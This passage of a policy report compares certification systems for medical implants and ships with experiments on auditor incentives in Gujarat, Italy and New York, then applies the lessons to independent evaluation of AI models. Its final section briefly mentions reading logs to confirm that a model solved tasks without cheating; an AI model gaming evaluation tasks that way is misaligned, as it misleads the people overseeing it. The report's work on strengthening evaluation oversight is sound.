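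The director of the Slovak institute accused the reporters of manipulating the evidence. The Slovak Spectator's *Slovakia accused of licensing dangerous replacement joints made in Asia* (2012) reports that the responsible Slovak office called the institute's replies non-binding "consultations". A provisional approval is weaker evidence than a certificate, because a full review might still have found the danger. But according to Mesh Medical Device News Desk, the investigators concluded that most notified bodies were reluctant to demand clinical data and lacked the capacity to challenge it.

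Stricter standards at most notified bodies would not have been enough, because a manufacturer needs only one certificate to sell throughout the EU. Europe had more than 70 notified bodies at the time. If 70 had been strict and five lenient, a manufacturer with a dangerous product could have gone to one of the five.

### Skill, incentive and mandate

TÜV did not need experience of making implants to detect PIP's fraud. Simple arithmetic could have revealed the discrepancy in the purchasing records, and any laboratory could have tested the gel. TÜV's mandate was a larger part of the problem, since the law let a notified body certify implants for years without testing one or making an unannounced visit.

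TÜV also had a financial reason not to inspect PIP too closely, because PIP was its client. TÜV could make unannounced visits but never made one to PIP, and a certifier that treated its clients as suspects might have lost some of them to competitors. No court has found that TÜV ignored the fraud to keep PIP's business, and carelessness could also explain its behaviour.

Metal-on-metal hips took more skill to assess. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* describes how a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson introduced one such hip, the ASR, in 2003. European rules allowed a manufacturer to avoid new clinical trials by arguing that an implant was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Reviewers therefore needed enough engineering and clinical knowledge to judge whether small design changes might matter inside a patient. Some notified bodies were badly equipped to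 do this. *Europeans are left to their own devices*, a 2011 *BMJ* article, reports that officials at a British regulator's meeting noted that some had only two or three staff.

The rules on equivalence were also too weak, so a skilled reviewer could have followed them and still approved a dangerous hip. Competition made the problem worse. By 2008, according to ICIJ, European Commission officials knew that notified bodies competing for business were routinely certifying new high-risk implants without seeing evidence to support them. The undercover test is mainly evidence of this pressure to win business, because EVPU's staff advertised their speed and price, which matter to a manufacturer, rather than their skill at finding faults.

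### The reforms

In 2008 the Commission considered transferring the assessment of high-risk devices to the European Medicines Agency, a public body that evaluates drugs. Doctors, academics and patients largely supported the transfer, while manufacturers and notified bodies opposed it. The Commission abandoned the idea in 2012, and the EU tried to improve the notified bodies instead.

From 2013, officials from other member states and the Commission joined national authorities in inspecting notified bodies. These joint assessments made it harder for a country to protect a weak notified body that brought it business. The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from 75 to 58 over several years, according to *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe*. The Commission also recommended that notified bodies conduct unannounced audits.

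The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, made much of this binding law. Every notified body had to apply for a new designation, and a joint team inspects each applicant. At least once every five years, the notified body must visit each manufacturer unannounced and test a sample of its products. An auditor normally may not lead audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. For some high-risk implants, a panel of outside experts may also review the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence.

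These changes address the failures of mandate and skill better than the failure of incentive. A notified body must now do the tests that would probably have caught PIP, and must employ people who can question a manufacturer's clinical claims. But manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies. The Regulation makes it harder to shop around, because a manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and must disclose earlier refusals. The manufacturer can still apply to the one it expects to be most lenient.

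### The cost of stricter rules

The new rules left Europe short of notified bodies. The first was designated under them in January 2019, and only 11 had been designated by February 2020. Existing devices also needed new certificates, so the remaining bodies had more devices to review, and each review took more work. The number of notified bodies later recovered to about 50, but they all had to recruit from the same limited supply of qualified reviewers.

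When the Commission asked for more time in January 2023, it reported that manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications by October 2022 and that notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. More than 21,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire between the start of 2023 and May 2024. Notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then. Certification commonly took 13 to 18 months.

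The EU therefore postponed the deadline for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk (Crowell & Moring, *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules*). This kept useful devices on the market, but patients can still receive implants that no notified body has assessed under the stricter rules. Manufacturers were partly to blame for the delay, since many had not prepared for the new requirements.

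The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists uncertainty for companies and delays in patients' access to devices among the Regulation's problems. Delays can harm patients, as bad approvals can, but the harm is less visible, and patients cannot sue a notified body over an implant they never received.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed loosening the rules. According to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission issues proposal to simplify medical devices regulations* (2025), certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would instead carry out periodic reviews based on risk. Manufacturers could also rely more often on clinical data from an equivalent device or on non-clinical evidence. Casus Consulting's *MDR/IVDR reform proposal COM(2025)1023* (2026) adds that routine audits could take place every two years instead of every year where justifiable, and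 that notified bodies would review fewer technical files. A separate draft covers notified bodies' deadlines, quotations and costs.

Less frequent audits may do little harm. TÜV made announced visits to PIP almost every year and still missed the fraud, so what auditors examine probably matters more than how often they come. The looser rules on clinical evidence are riskier, because the ASR hip reached the European market through equivalence. The proposal is not yet law, and Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU (2026).

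### Evidence on the quality of certification

Nobody has shown that the 2017 Regulation made devices safer, and Europe has collected little of the data needed to find out. When ICIJ investigated in 2018, no authority kept a register of the devices on sale, and estimates of their number ranged from about 500,000 to 750,000. Reports of suspected injuries and malfunctions had almost tripled in Germany in nine years, but several countries attributed such increases partly to better reporting. National regulators refused to publish the reports, so outside researchers could not compare notified bodies by how often the devices they approved went wrong.

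The Commission dropped its plan for a central regulator partly because it believed that European devices were as safe as those in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews high-risk devices itself. It relied on studies by Boston Consulting Group, which found almost identical recall rates in the two places. The device industry had paid for the studies. Recall rates are also a poor measure of safety, because they depend on how well the authorities detect faults. If Europe let twice as many dangerous devices onto the market but detected half as large a share of them, the recall rates would be the same.

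In May 2012 the FDA responded to claims that Europe regulated devices better by listing a dozen unsafe or ineffective devices that the EU had approved and the FDA had not. PIP's implant and the ASR hip were among the devices the FDA had rejected, according to a submission to British MPs published by the BMJ (2012). The list shows that American review stopped some dangerous products. But the FDA chose the examples, and left out any good devices that helped European patients before Americans could get them.

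Hwang and colleagues published a more systematic comparison of 309 heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices in the *BMJ* in 2016. They found that 27% of the devices approved first in the EU later had safety alerts or recalls, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. The difference remained after they adjusted for the type of device, but manufacturers may have taken less proven designs to Europe first.

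Even a fair comparison of the two systems would not show that government reviewers are better than private ones, because the FDA usually demanded clinical trials for novel high-risk devices and European law often did not. Under European rules, FDA staff might have approved some of the same hip implants.

The FDA's third-party programme is a closer test, because private and government reviewers apply the same standard. Since the late 1990s, manufacturers of some low- and moderate-risk devices have been able to pay an accredited private organisation to review their applications. The FDA then makes the final decision, usually within 30 days. For years its staff routinely repeated much of the private reviewers' work, and it did not publish a plan to stop until 2018. This suggests that the FDA doubted the quality of the private reviews, though an agency may also be reluctant to give up familiar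 work. The programme excludes devices in the highest risk class, so it provides no evidence on whether private reviewers working to American standards would have rejected PIP's implants.

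## Classification societies and the certification of ships

Shipowners, like makers of medical devices, choose and pay their certifiers. These certifiers, called classification societies, write technical rules for ships, approve designs, and survey ships during construction and throughout their working lives. They have assessed ships for more than 250 years without building any themselves. Their record is easier to study than that of notified bodies, because port inspectors publish how often they detain ships over faults for which a society was responsible.

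### How owners came to pay for the insurers' inspections

In the 18th century, insurers who met at Lloyd's coffee house in London often had to price cover for ships they had never seen. A society founded there in 1760, now Lloyd's Register, sent surveyors to examine ships and published its first Register Book in 1764. According to a University of Oxford case study, the register was mainly meant to inform insurers, many of whom sat on the society's committee, though merchants used it too. The surveyors graded each hull A, E, I, O or U, and its equipment good, middling or bad, according to an account from the University of Greenwich.

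The insurers paid for this register through subscriptions, so the people who would lose money on a bad ship controlled the inspection. Shipowners who disliked the grades started a rival register in 1799, and the two merged in 1834. During the 19th century the societies moved from grading ships to setting standards, and a ship today is either in class or out of it. The owner or builder now hires the society. Insurers, lenders and charterers still rely on the result (Livingstone 2023, *The Evolution of Class*), but they no longer choose the inspector.

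Societies also work for governments. A ship needs safety certificates from its flag state, the country where it is registered, and many flag states leave the surveys and paperwork to a society. The society then represents the government, but the shipowner it inspects pays for this work too, much as Boeing pays the employees who are authorised to represent the FAA.

More than 50 organisations offer ship classification. Twelve of them belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), and REMPEC's *International Association of Classification Societies (IACS)* puts their share of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage at over 90%.

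### Expertise without building

A shipyard knows its own designs well but may see little of a ship after delivery. A classification society follows ships from many yards for decades, as they corrode, crack and undergo repairs. IACS (2022) explains that societies base their rules on this experience and on research. Its members also agree on common minimum requirements. Societies employ naval architects and marine engineers, and they study accidents. Their history is good evidence that an evaluator can become expert without building the product, provided it hires people who understand construction and sees enough examples.

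That expertise is less useful if each society keeps its records to itself. The tanker Erika, which broke in two off Brittany in December 1999, was one of eight similar ships from a Japanese yard. CPEM's *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, the official French investigation, found that these ships weighed about 1,000 tonnes less than comparable tankers and that most had structural problems at some stage. In 1995 one of them needed 107 tonnes of new steel on its main deck alone. IACS members classed all eight ships but did not exchange information about them.

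Many classification societies also sell advice to shipowners and shipyards, which creates the same kind of conflict of interest as Andersen's consultancy work for Enron. Putting the consultants in a separate subsidiary keeps them apart from the surveyors, but the subsidiary's profits usually go to the same parent company.

### What surveyors knew about the Erika

The Erika was 24 years old when it sank and had sailed under eight names and three flags. Four societies had classed it in turn. Rescuers saved all 26 crew, but much of its cargo of about 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil polluted several hundred kilometres of coast.

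In April 1997 the French society Bureau Veritas, which then classed the tanker Erika, found two of its ballast tanks in an unacceptable condition and required repairs. These tanks hold seawater to keep the ship stable. The ship's manager wanted to move to RINA, an Italian society, whose surveyor spent two days aboard in February 1998. The surveyor found that corrosion had removed between 18% and 68% of the deck plating's thickness in places and that frames in the ballast tanks were cracked. RINA would not accept the ship without major repairs.

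The Erika went to a yard in Montenegro that summer. A company approved by RINA measured the steel's thickness at about 7,000 points, which CPEM considered too few for a ship that size. The yard replaced about 100 tonnes of steel, and RINA gave the ship its highest class.

RINA carried out the Erika's next annual survey in two parts. In August 1999 it inspected only the engine and the system that keeps explosive gas out of the tanks. Between 22 and 24 November its surveyor inspected the ballast tanks and saw that the beams supporting the deck had become thinner, but nobody measured by how much. RINA asked for measurements by January and let the ship sail. A company reportedly came aboard in Cartagena to take them but postponed the work because it lacked some equipment. The ship broke up 18 days after the survey.

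RINA's surveyors were therefore skilled enough to find the corrosion, but they did not establish how dangerous it was before the ship went back to sea. They may have wanted to avoid delaying a client. CPEM remarks that commercial conditions undoubtedly limit what societies can do. But RINA had been willing to turn the same ship away in February 1998, so fear of losing business does not fully explain what they did.

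Calculations for CPEM suggest that the missing measurements mattered because a hull can meet the overall standard for strength and still contain a fatal weak spot. With the thicknesses recorded in 1998, the ship's resistance to bending at the deck was still 3.4% above the IACS minimum in the section that later failed. The ship could have withstood the storm if every part had remained firmly attached. But steel plating relies on the beams welded to it. If a single beam had come loose, the stress needed to buckle one panel of the deck would have dropped from 155 to 43 megapascals.

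Other inspectors had little chance of finding the structural problems inside the Erika's ballast tanks. Port inspectors examined the ship at least once a year from 1996 and detained it twice, and oil companies inspected it seven times in its final year. None of them examined the structure inside the tanks, usually because the ship was loading or unloading. The oil companies' inspectors repeated what the ship's officers or RINA, its classification society, had reported. These seemingly independent checks therefore all relied on the crew and RINA's surveyors for the condition of that structure.

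### What the courts decided about RINA

The French courts convicted RINA of causing pollution, along with Total, the oil company that had chartered the ship, and the heads of the companies that owned and managed it. The Cour de cassation (2012) upheld the convictions. The courts fined RINA and Total €375,000 each, and the defendants together owed about €200 million in damages.

An international treaty normally directs claims for oil pollution to the shipowner. According to a summary by CMI, an association of maritime lawyers, the court held that victims could also claim from others who had acted recklessly, knowing that damage would probably result. The court found that Total, too, would have discovered signs of the ship's weakness if it had properly followed its own inspection procedures.

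RINA had also certified the safety management of Panship, the company responsible for maintaining the Erika (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2010). If RINA had found serious neglect on the ship, it would have cast doubt on its own approval of Panship.

### The Prestige and the El Faro

The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) classed the Prestige, a tanker that broke up off Spain in November 2002. The ship spilled about 63,000 tons of oil, according to gCaptain's *ABS Cleared in ‘Prestige’ Liability Suit* (2012). Conflict of Laws' *ABS not responsible for the Prestige disaster* reports that Spain claimed ABS had negligently passed the ship six months before it broke up. Spain also cited a fax in which the ship's master had warned ABS about structural problems.

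Spain sued in New York for more than $1 billion. *Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping, et al* (Swain, 2010) lists ABS's consultancy business among the defendants, along with the society itself. The trial court held that ABS owed Spain no duty of care in these circumstances. In 2012 an appeal court left that question open but decided that Spain had too little evidence of recklessness to go to trial (*Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping*, Justia, 2012). *Legal Lookout* (Block, 2012) explains that the fax and Spain's other complaints could have amounted to negligence at most.

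French and American judges both made a society's liability depend on recklessness, but reached opposite results on different evidence. This high standard protects societies from ruin over an honest mistake. The fee for surveying a tanker is tiny compared with a $1 billion claim, and few societies could take on old ships if they had to guarantee them to every coastal state. But the standard also means that a society that was careless but not reckless may pay nothing to the people its certificate was supposed to protect.

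France brought a separate case against ABS over the Prestige. ABS argued that it had certified the ship on behalf of the Bahamas and therefore shared that country's immunity from foreign courts. The question reached the Cour de cassation (2019). In 2020, in a case about a ferry that RINA had certified for Panama, the EU's Court of Justice held that a society does not gain immunity merely by doing paid work for a flag state.

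ABS also classed the El Faro, a 40-year-old American cargo ship that sank near the Bahamas in Hurricane Joaquin on 1 October 2015, killing all 33 people aboard. Water entered a cargo hold through an open hatch and later through ventilation openings. The US Coast Guard had delegated much of the ship's inspection to ABS. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the captain for sailing too close to the storm, and also criticised the operator's weak safety management.

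The Coast Guard's investigators found serious faults in the system of delegated inspection, although the loss of the El Faro was not simply a failure of certification. On its sister ship, the El Yunque, they found corrosion in the ventilation trunks that had gone uncorrected for years under both ABS and the Coast Guard. It was hard to establish whether the El Faro had the same fault, because the wreck lay about 4,600 metres down. The Coast Guard had also given its inspectors too little training in overseeing societies. Like the FAA, it had delegated work without checking closely enough how well it was done. In 2018 Congress ordered the Coast Guard to set up an office to oversee the societies and to publish data on how well American ships comply with the rules.

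### What port inspectors' records show

Port inspectors provide a check that shipowners do not pay for and cannot choose. Under an agreement called the Paris MoU, European and Canadian maritime authorities inspect foreign ships that call at their ports and detain those with serious faults. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 688 detentions in 16,474 inspections during 2025. In roughly 100 of these detentions, or about 15%, the inspectors held a classification society responsible for at least one of the faults. The share was higher in 2001, at 22% (380 of 1,699 detentions), according to MarineLink.

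The Paris MoU's combined figures for 2023–2025 show a large difference between IACS members and other societies. A ship can appear under more than one society, so the inspection total below is higher than the number of ship visits.

| Society or group | Inspections | Detentions involving the society's responsibility | Rate | Limit for the top rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | 107 |
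| DNV (Norway) | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | 335 |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | 118 |
| Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (Japan) | 8,908 | 42 | 0.47% | 156 |
| All 12 IACS members | 69,352 | 172 | 0.25% | – |
| 19 other named societies | 4,490 | 95 | 2.1% | – |

The detention rate for non-members was more than eight times as high. Their surveyors may be less skilled or more lenient, but non-members also class different ships. Suppose two societies are equally strict, and inspectors detain sound ships 0.2% of the time and run-down ones 4% of the time. If run-down ships make up 2% of the first society's fleet and half of the second's, their detention rates will be about 0.28% and 2.1%. Differences in the ships could therefore account for the entire gap.

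Ships vary widely in quality. Between 2023 and 2025, inspectors detained ships flying Cameroon's flag in 44 of 138 inspections, and ships flying Norway's flag in 23 of 1,742. In 2001, 78% of the detentions for which inspectors blamed a classification society involved ships whose flags were on the Paris MoU's black list of poor performers. Alan Cubbin, then chairman of the Paris MoU's committee, suggested that societies should become "more discriminating in whom they represent".

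His remark points to a limit to the societies' defence. A society that certifies many run-down ships cannot attribute all its detentions to bad luck, because it is supposed to demand repairs or refuse the certificate. But a fair comparison between societies would need to use similar ships, because the type of ship alone affects the detention rate. In 2025, inspectors detained bulk carriers in 5.4% of inspections and gas carriers in 1.4%, so a society with many bulk carriers will tend to look worse.

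*On ship Detentions* (2023) used monthly data from the European and Asian inspection systems for 2010 to 2021, and found that a ship's society and flag were among the main factors explaining detentions. A ship's society therefore helps to predict detention, but moving the same ship to another society might not change its condition. The finding is also partly circular, because inspectors consider a society's past performance when choosing which of its ships to examine.

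Port inspections are also poor at finding hidden structural damage. A month before the Erika sank, Russian inspectors noted unpainted marks on its hull and problems with lifebuoys and protective clothing. ABS has the lowest detention rate of any large society in the table, but it had classed both the Prestige and the El Faro. It may have improved since then, but a society can also have very few detentions and still make a rare, disastrous mistake.

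### Public ratings

The Paris MoU rates each society's performance as high, medium, low or very low. Its benchmark is detentions in 2% of inspections, with a margin for chance. For a society with *N* inspections, the limit for a high rating is 0.02*N* − 0.5 − 1.645√(0.02*N* × 0.98) detentions. For RINA, with 6,878 inspections, the limit is 118. RINA had 25 detentions, so it could have had more than four times as many and kept its high rating.

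The ratings therefore separate good societies from very bad ones but do little to distinguish the large societies from one another. They can also miss a decline in quality. The Paris MoU reports that serious faults attributed to societies remained unusually numerous in 2025 and calls this a measurable decline in the quality of some of them, but it had not yet affected the ratings. The underlying counts, which the Paris MoU also publishes, are more informative.

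A society's rating forms part of the risk profile that determines how often inspectors visit a ship. The latest ratings have counted towards these profiles since 1 July 2026, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*. An owner whose society has a good record can expect fewer inspections, which gives societies a commercial reason to be strict.

Some evidence suggests that the inspections themselves help. *Targeting with combined risk dimensions* (2018) cites earlier work by Cariou and colleagues, who found that a ship tends to have fewer faults the more often inspectors return to it. This finding concerns shipowners rather than classification societies, and it cannot apply to ships that stay away from the ports. The Paris MoU warns that a growing number of ships with false flags or fraudulent certificates pass through its members' waters without calling at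 their ports.

### Owners who switch societies

An owner who dislikes a classification society's demands can look for another society. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake* reported complaints after the Erika sank that this was too easy. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, looked for this behaviour in about 7,500 ships over six years. They found that ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag or society, as were ships that had changed before.

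The owners' motives are harder to establish. Some may want a more lenient surveyor. But because inspectors consider the society's record when choosing ships, an owner can also benefit from moving to a society with a better record, which may be stricter. A change may also follow a sale to an owner who intends to repair the ship. Cariou and Wolff show that worse ships change societies more often, which makes it harder to compare societies by their detention rates, but they do not show that the new society is usually more lenient.

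When the Erika moved to RINA, IACS rules already required a ship's new society to take over the old society's outstanding demands for repairs and report back to it. But in November 1999, 17 months after the move, an Exxon inspector found that drawings the transfer procedure required were still missing from the ship.

### Regulation 391/2009

The EU tightened its control of classification societies after the tankers Erika and Prestige sank, and later replaced its earlier rules with Regulation 391/2009. A society needs EU recognition before member states can delegate work to it. When a ship changes society, the old one must hand over the ship's complete history, and the new one can issue certificates only after the owner has completed overdue surveys and outstanding repairs. An owner therefore cannot switch societies to avoid an expensive repair that the old one demanded, though the new society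 could still be more lenient at the next survey.

The Regulation also bars shipowners and builders from controlling a society, and bars a society from depending substantially on a single company for its revenue. Societies and their surveyors may not inspect ships if they have business, personal or family links with the owners. These rules would prevent one large client from dominating a society, but they do not remove the pressure to keep many small clients.

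The European Commission has to assess each recognised society at least every two years. It can withdraw recognition or impose fines of up to 5% of the society's average annual turnover from the work covered by the Regulation. A society earning €400 million a year from such work could be fined €20 million, far more than it would earn from retaining an ordinary client. The recognised societies also had to set up an independent body to audit their quality systems. These audits can reveal missing procedures or untrained staff, but an auditor who checks only the paperwork could approve a survey like the Erika's, in which the surveyor recorded the corrosion and set a date for measuring it.

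It is hard to tell whether the Regulation has made ships safer. The societies the EU recognises are mostly IACS members, and their low detention rates may partly reflect the ships they attract. A better test would compare ships that changed society before and after the new transfer rules with similar ships that did not.

### Insurers as users of certificates

Insurers still have a reason to want strict surveys, because they pay when a ship sinks. Under many cargo policies, the ship must be classed by an IACS member or the premium is higher. The mutual clubs that insure owners against claims for pollution and injury also send their own surveyors to some older ships. An owner who leaves a respected society may therefore have trouble getting insurance.

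This pressure from insurers probably helps keep the worst societies out of much of the market, but it is less precise than in the nuclear industry, where the operators' insurer bases each plant's premium on its grade. An insurer can learn little about an individual ship from its society's membership of IACS. Insurers also have less reason to worry about damage above their policy limits. The Erika was insured for both loss and pollution, and all four societies that had classed it were IACS members.

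## What changes when inspectors are paid and chosen differently

Researchers cannot tell from port inspectors' records how much a ship survey is affected by the owner choosing and paying the surveyor. To measure such an effect, they need cases in which somebody changes inspectors' pay, or how clients choose them, but not the inspection itself. Governments and companies have occasionally made such changes for their own reasons, and four economists made one as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

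### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire and pay a private firm for an environmental audit every year. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed scientific or engineering degrees, could lose their certification for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

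Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost around 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, inferred from this gap that many auditors were not taking all the measurements. The researchers tested a different system for two years with the regulator's help.

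The researchers took all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed such an audit and randomly put about half under new rules. Each of these plants had to use an auditor drawn by lot, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

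Towards the end, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but in the back-checks 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings lay just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit, and the new rules cut these false reports by about 80%.

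Greater skill does not explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were much less likely to report that a plant complied when they were randomly assigned to it. They evidently knew how to measure pollution but had lacked a reason to report it.

The plants responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power when a reading was slightly over the limit, but usually did when a reading was more than ten times the limit, so honest reports mainly changed behaviour at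 plants that risked a serious penalty.

The size of the reduction is uncertain because the estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. They also warned that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

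### Which of the new rules mattered

The experiment cannot show which of the new rules made auditors more honest, because the researchers introduced random assignment, pooled pay and back-checks together. They had too few plants to test each rule separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. Without back-checks, auditors could have kept the extra money or passed some back to the plant. A reputation for leniency would still have helped auditors win clients if there had been back-checks but no random assignment. Random assignment at the old price would not have covered the cost of the measurements.

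The bonus may have had a separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed to the jump.

Italy later changed how municipalities got their auditors but kept the same pay rules. Mayors had chosen the accountants who audited their budgets, until a 2011 law replaced this with a random draw. Each municipality switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, between December 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used these staggered dates to compare 5,603 municipalities.

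The share of auditors who served a second term in the same place fell from 57% to 1%. Municipalities spent 9% more on repaying debt and increased their net surpluses by 8%, largely by collecting more property tax. The improvement came mainly from places whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. It also seemed larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and so was still hoping for reappointment.

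Barone, Conti and colleagues studied the same law in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest* (2020) and found that reported surpluses fell. They concluded that the new auditors had stopped approving flattering accounts. In central and southern Italy, the accounts also came closer to Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit comes first in unmanipulated figures. They found no such change for the country as a whole.

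The two studies define a surplus differently and use different comparison groups, which may explain why their results conflict. But both count their result as a success for random assignment, one because finances improved and the other because the accounts became more honest. The Gujarat researchers could compare auditors' reports with a second measurement, but nobody rechecked the Italian accounts, so it is hard to tell which interpretation is right.

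### Fixed fees and free choice in New York

New York State fixes the price of a vehicle emissions test but lets drivers choose where to have it. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 private stations from 2007 to 2010. A test cost about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Most stations earned far more from servicing and repairs than from tests. Drivers whose car had failed were 11% less likely to return the following year.

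A station's pass rate was about 0.07 percentage points higher for each additional station within 0.2 miles. Only 7% of cars failed, so each nearby rival meant that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The increase in the pass rate was slightly larger after the researchers allowed for each car's model, age and mileage and for the area.

The researchers did not measure the cars' exhaust themselves, so they had to rule out other explanations. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. Competition affected results for cars built before 2001, whose test was easier to cheat, but had little effect on newer ones. It also did not affect results for luxury cars, whose owners were less inclined to switch stations. New stations, which most needed customers, responded to each rival about four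 times as strongly as established ones did. Together, these patterns make leniency by far the most likely explanation.

A fixed fee therefore does not stop inspectors from competing by being lenient if clients can choose between them. This suggests that random assignment was an important part of the Gujarat package. It also means that more AI evaluators would help if they all tested a model, but could hurt if the developer picked one, because each would then have a reason to be the least demanding.

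Competition does not always have this effect. In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) shows that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by finding a niche. AI evaluators already specialise to some extent, which may reduce the pressure on them.

### Who pays for bond ratings and factory audits

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's and Standard and Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and S&P did the same in 1974. During the four years in between, the two agencies often rated the same bond while the issuer paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

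Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's before S&P began charging issuers. Its ratings then rose to match Moody's, but only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too. The comparison shows only that S&P became more generous, not that it became less accurate, because its earlier ratings could have been too harsh.

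Duflo and colleagues cite more recent supporting evidence from Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by issuers had more business at stake.

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop around for high ratings, but argues that taking away their choice of agency would not by itself make ratings more accurate. An agency with no reason to flatter issuers may still have little reason to work hard. The Gujarat researchers dealt with this by paying a bonus for accuracy.

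Clothing and electronics brands hire private auditors to check conditions at their suppliers' factories. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results.

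Auditors reported 6.5 violations on average, and 0.6 fewer when the supplier or its agent paid instead of the brand. The brand nearly always decided who paid, so the difference doesn't simply reflect suppliers with something to hide choosing to pay.

Teams also reported 0.14 more violations for each extra course that their best-trained member had taken. At that rate, about four more courses would offset the effect of having the supplier pay. Reported violations rose with experience too, though at a diminishing rate. A graduate degree made no clear difference. Teams reported 4% fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before, even after the researchers allowed for improvements between audits. Returning auditors may have grown friendly with managers, or kept looking at the same things.

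These results have two main limits. The company did not assign auditors at random, although it chose them mostly for their languages and availability. Nobody inspected the factories a second time, so a longer list of violations could reflect a better inspection or a fussier one.

### What a back-check of an AI evaluation would require

A pollution back-check is simple because the second team can measure the same pipe or chimney with the same method and compare the result with a legal limit. To repeat an AI evaluation, the second evaluator would need the same access to the model's reasoning and internal workings, and the developer would have to preserve the model as the first evaluator tested it, with the same safeguards switched on or off. The first evaluator would have to hand over the tasks, prompts, tools, token budget, grading method and logs.

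Comparing evaluators' results may settle very little if they use different tests. For example, AISI's and Anthropic's simulations of newer Claude models measured different things, so neither can serve as a back-check on the other.

Even if a test is repeated exactly, its results will vary by chance. Suppose a model has a 35% chance of breaking into a simulated network on each attempt. If two honest evaluators each run 10 attempts, their success counts will differ by three or more about 24% of the time. With 100 attempts each, a gap of 30 successes would be strong evidence that they had done something differently. But long hacking tests are expensive, and AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview only 10 attempts at each of AISI's simulated networks.

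A back-check would also have to distinguish dishonesty from lack of skill. The second evaluator should therefore repeat the original test exactly as recorded before trying to improve the prompts. If the repeat gives a very different score, the first evaluator may have misreported the result. If the score changes only with better prompts, the first evaluator may have been honest but less skilful.

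This makes Gujarat's accuracy bonus risky to copy. An unusually skilled AI evaluator might discover an ability that the back-checker misses, and would then lose money for a correct finding. Evaluators might also settle on a conventional method because they expect the back-checker to use it.

Some checks take much less work, such as reading the logs to confirm that a model solved a task without cheating. A broad judgement is harder to check. A second team would need weeks with the same confidential records and interviews to repeat METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic, and it could reach a different conclusion even if both teams were honest.

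AI evaluators also do fewer assessments than pollution auditors, so back-checkers would have to repeat a larger share of their work. In Gujarat, one audit team could cover up to 15 plants a year. If each plant independently had a 20% chance of being back-checked, a team with 15 plants would have about a 4% chance of avoiding any back-check. At the same rate, an evaluator with five assessments a year would have a 33% chance. To bring that down to 4%, back-checkers would have to repeat about half of the assessments.

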